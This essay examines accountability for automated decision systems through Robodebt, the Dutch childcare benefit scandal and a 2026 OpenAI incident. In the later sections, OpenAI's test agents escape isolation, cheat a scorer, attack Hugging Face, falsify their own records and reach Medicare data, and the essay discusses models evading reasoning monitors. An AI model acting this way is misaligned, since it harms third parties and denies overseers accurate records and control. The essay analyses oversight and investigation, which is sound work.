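| Actor | Australian government departments | Dutch tax authorities | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Forum | Royal Commission | Parliamentary committee and data protection authority | Hugging Face and the public, plus three invited investigators | Australian parliamentary committee |
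| Information available | Over 958,000 documents, 115 witnesses | Internal documents, testimony under oath | About 1,300 agent transcripts, which only the investigators saw | OpenAI's testimony, government emails |
| Delay | Eight years from the scheme's start to the Commission's report | About seven years from the model's introduction to the committee's report | Eight days from the end of the attack to OpenAI's disclosure | 84 days from the access to OpenAI's email |
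| Consequence | Findings against officials, after a court case had ended the scheme | Government resigned, compensation, a fine | OpenAI paused some training and tightened its controls | Apology, government review, legislation planned for 2027 |

### A debt that anyone could recalculate

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme traced the scheme to a Department of Human Services proposal that the Minister for Social Services put forward as a budget measure in 2015. The government wanted to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It divided a person's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. The difference became the basis of a debt, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

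Suppose a student named Liam received a benefit of $500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights while he had no job. He then stopped claiming and earned $2,000 a fortnight from work for the other 13 fortnights of the tax year, or $26,000 in all. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150 a fortnight.

| While Liam was on benefits | What happened | What averaging assumed |
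|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $75 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,525 |

The alleged debt is 13 × 0.5 × (26,000 ÷ 26 − 150) = $5,525. The inputs and the arithmetic are correct, but averaging has moved half of Liam's wages into months when he had none. Someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight and hid it would get the same bill, because their annual income would be the same. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who wrote a report for the Commission, points out on Austaxpolicy that students were particularly unlikely to earn steadily over a tax year, because it doesn't coincide with the academic year.

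The government could have given Liam a completely faithful explanation of his debt. It could even have added the counterfactual that he would have owed nothing if his income for the year had been $3,900 or less. But it couldn't justify the debt, because it had no evidence of what he earned in the fortnights when he claimed. It left recipients to find that evidence themselves, which could mean asking a former employer for payslips several years old.

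Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Many people understood the fault at the time. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017. Oversight bodies held several inquiries, and members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, ruled against averaging in numerous individual cases. The scheme continued regardless, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

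Those rulings helped only the people who had brought the cases. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level and the government didn't appeal, so there was no public ruling to protect everyone else. The scheme ended after the government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that it had no proper basis for one woman's debt.

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, had much stronger powers when she began the Royal Commission in August 2022. The government produced more than 958,000 documents for her inquiry, and she heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). She found that the departments' use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. She also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation, and that the departments had misled the Ombudsman during an investigation in 2017.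 Even a clear explanation of Liam's debt would not have included any of this, which came out because Holmes could compel officials to hand over their files and answer questions about them.

She reported in July 2023, too late to prevent the harm. According to SBS, she recommended higher welfare payments instead of a compensation scheme, which she thought would be too complex to set up. One welfare group replied that victims still needed compensation.

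### A risk score without a reason

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk classification model that the Dutch tax authorities used to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Civil servants had to review the applications that the model flagged. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that they received no information about why an application had a high score.

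The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reported the conclusion of Amnesty's researchers that non-citizens received higher scores. The Dutch data protection authority had already found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

An attribution on the caseworker's screen might have exposed the problem, because a caseworker who saw "not a Dutch citizen" near the top could have asked what citizenship had to do with the cost of childcare. But he might also have taken it as a reason to search the file harder, especially if he already distrusted foreign applicants. In a study by Selten and colleagues, Dutch police officers trusted advice more when it matched their instincts. An auditor with access to the model wouldn't have needed explanations of individual scores, because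 the list of inputs showed that the model used citizenship.

The model also doesn't account for all of the harm. A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath, and its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, strongly criticized how the authorities applied the law. A parent who couldn't document a small part of her childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, and the courts upheld this for years. Other families came under suspicion because investigators distrusted their childminding agency, whatever score the model gave them, so better explanations of the scores would not have helped them.

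Parents knew even less than the caseworkers. Unlike Liam, who could at least work out that his debt was wrong, Dutch parents often couldn't find out what they had supposedly done. Some who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text.

After the committee reported, the government promised €30,000 to each wronged parent and then resigned in January 2021. The data protection authority later fined the tax authorities €2.75 million. Other public bodies have nevertheless continued to profile people. Amnesty International Australia's *Amnesty report finds automated risk profiling systems breach human rights* gives Danish checks for benefit fraud and French residence permits as more recent examples.

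### The victim's account and the owner's account

Hugging Face gave the first public account of the July attack. On 16 July, not yet knowing who was responsible, it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and that it had informed law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but couldn't identify the model behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

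The victim could therefore describe much of what had happened to it but not why. OpenAI had the model, its instructions and the records of its reasoning. On 20 July, the company connected its own agents to the attack, and it said so publicly the next day.

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents had been taking a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart from each other and off the internet, but they found ways around both restrictions. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before, and agents given those tasks tended to look for ways to cheat instead of giving up.

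OpenAI's disclosures about its staff matter more for oversight, because they show that relevant information didn't reach the people who decided whether to restart testing. In late May, one team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or what it implied, and testing resumed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

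OpenAI also had programs that monitored its models' written reasoning during many training runs, but it hadn't switched them on for these tests. The company says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next incident, because OpenAI had tuned it for this kind of behaviour using what its investigation found. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's designers hadn't seen, and would also count false alarms.

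As part of the remedies, OpenAI says it is clarifying when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the incident. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), sets out their terms of access as well as their findings.

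They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment for the assessment. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, along with 1.2 million entries from the message board. They couldn't run the main model themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the terms. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text.

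The investigators' findings depended on how much data they had. On the first visit they had about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI then added about 200. When they traced a sample of messages back to the agents that had written them, they realised that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30 per cent of it. They did not learn until the third visit, when they had a nearly complete set, that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. Their report would have missed this if the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned.

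Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents mostly seemed to want information about the program that would score their test, so that they could trick it. They were trying to get past a check that OpenAI wasn't using. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

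The seven questions that the investigators and OpenAI had agreed on didn't cover some of the most important issues, including how training had produced this behaviour, whether the company's safeguards worked, and whether its remedies would work. METR itself had called for independent investigations to cover root causes and planned remedies, and acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

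A commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes, required by law if necessary.

The criticism is fair, although the investigation was still much better than relying on OpenAI's word. The three asked for more data and got it, and they published enough about their terms for readers to see the gaps. But they were only partly a forum in Bovens's sense, because they could ask questions and reach a judgement but could not impose consequences, and they depended on OpenAI to invite them back.

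### Agents' written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning as they work, which researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning, like any reasons a model states, may not match what produced its output. But unlike someone preparing an explanation for a forum, the agents wrote their reasoning while they worked and not to satisfy an investigator. To deceive the scorer, some agents tried to falsify the record of their actions, but they showed little interest in altering their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to look at it.

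The agents' reasoning was useful evidence of what they had recognised. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A log of that agent's actions would have shown that it used Hugging Face's systems, but not that it had identified them as off limits. The investigators could also compare the reasoning with the agents' messages and next actions.

There was far too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was assessing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. For example, it classified 97 of 100 agents as interested in the scorer, but the investigators didn't have time to check those classifications carefully.

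The record wasn't fully reliable either. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that an agent had falsified. All the examples the investigators found were small and obvious experiments, but a more skilful falsification would have been harder to notice. Outside readers can check even less, because OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only 30 passages of reasoning word for word, so they had to paraphrase the rest.

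This kind of evidence may also be getting weaker. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. These results come largely from tests with such instructions, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. Even so, it says that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

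Some outside experts are more worried about what other companies will do with the looped Transformer, the design Astra uses. They fear that competitors will take it further until people can't read a model's reasoning at all, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning monitorable.

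Until there is such a standard, investigators can treat written reasoning somewhat like a witness statement. An admission is informative, particularly if the agent's actions fit it, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence, and will be weaker still if models learn to leave admissions out. So investigators also need records that the agent can't alter, such as network logs on a separate machine.

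### An email about Medicare

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its earlier training and testing and found more breaches. In one, on 18 June, an unreleased model accessed non-public Medicare statistics while looking for answers during an evaluation. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The company says the model accessed no personal health records.

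The warning took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on papers tabled on 23 November. A company may believe it has given notice by emailing a general address, but the officials who have to act need to know that the warning has arrived and what it means.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had waited to speak to the affected organisations because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had since learned to inform them even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

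OpenAI understandably wanted to get its explanation right, but a warning serves a different purpose from an explanation. With a two-sentence warning in August, Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, could have started checking its own systems, and OpenAI could have sent the full account later. A rule that requires only a complete explanation gives a company a respectable reason to delay the warning.

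The hearing allowed elected politicians to question OpenAI in public, which the investigators' report on Hugging Face didn't. But the politicians had less access to evidence than the investigators, since they heard an executive's answers rather than inspecting the transcripts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined to attend. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans legislation for 2027. It has also considered making companies report cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI told the committee it would welcome such a requirement.

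### Selected failures and hindsight

All four cases came to public attention because something went badly wrong. If a caseworker reports that a model gave an odd reason, and her manager corrects the model that afternoon, there will be no public inquiry. The four cases can therefore show how explanation and oversight fail, but not how often they fail or work. They also leave out harms that nobody has discovered. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents by October, and in at least the Medicare case the victim hadn't known about the incident.

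Hindsight is another problem, because investigators who know the outcome look for the warnings that pointed to it, and those warnings then seem obvious. Suppose OpenAI's staff had filed 200 reports of strange agent behaviour in May and June, and one of them concerned the message board. Overlooking that report would be a worse failure if it stood out than if 50 others looked just as alarming and came to nothing. An investigator would therefore have to read all 200 reports to judge the staff fairly.

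This doubt applies less to Robodebt. The government had legal advice against averaging before the scheme began, and tribunal members kept ruling against it afterwards. Officials could have seen without hindsight that they might be acting unlawfully.

### Evaluators who arrive before the harm

An outside evaluator working inside the company before an incident could avoid some of these problems, because she would see ordinary runs as well as disastrous ones and could record what people knew at the time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for embedded third-party evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 and committed his company to having them. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

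On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An external auditor who visits once a year might confirm that a company has a procedure for reporting incidents without learning that a team had noticed a problem and told the wrong people. An embedded evaluator would be more likely to hear about it but, working beside the company's staff every day, might come to share their view of which problems are serious.

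Her usefulness would depend heavily on what she could do without the company's permission. If she had learned in August that an agent had been inside a Medicare portal, she would have needed the right to tell Services Australia herself.
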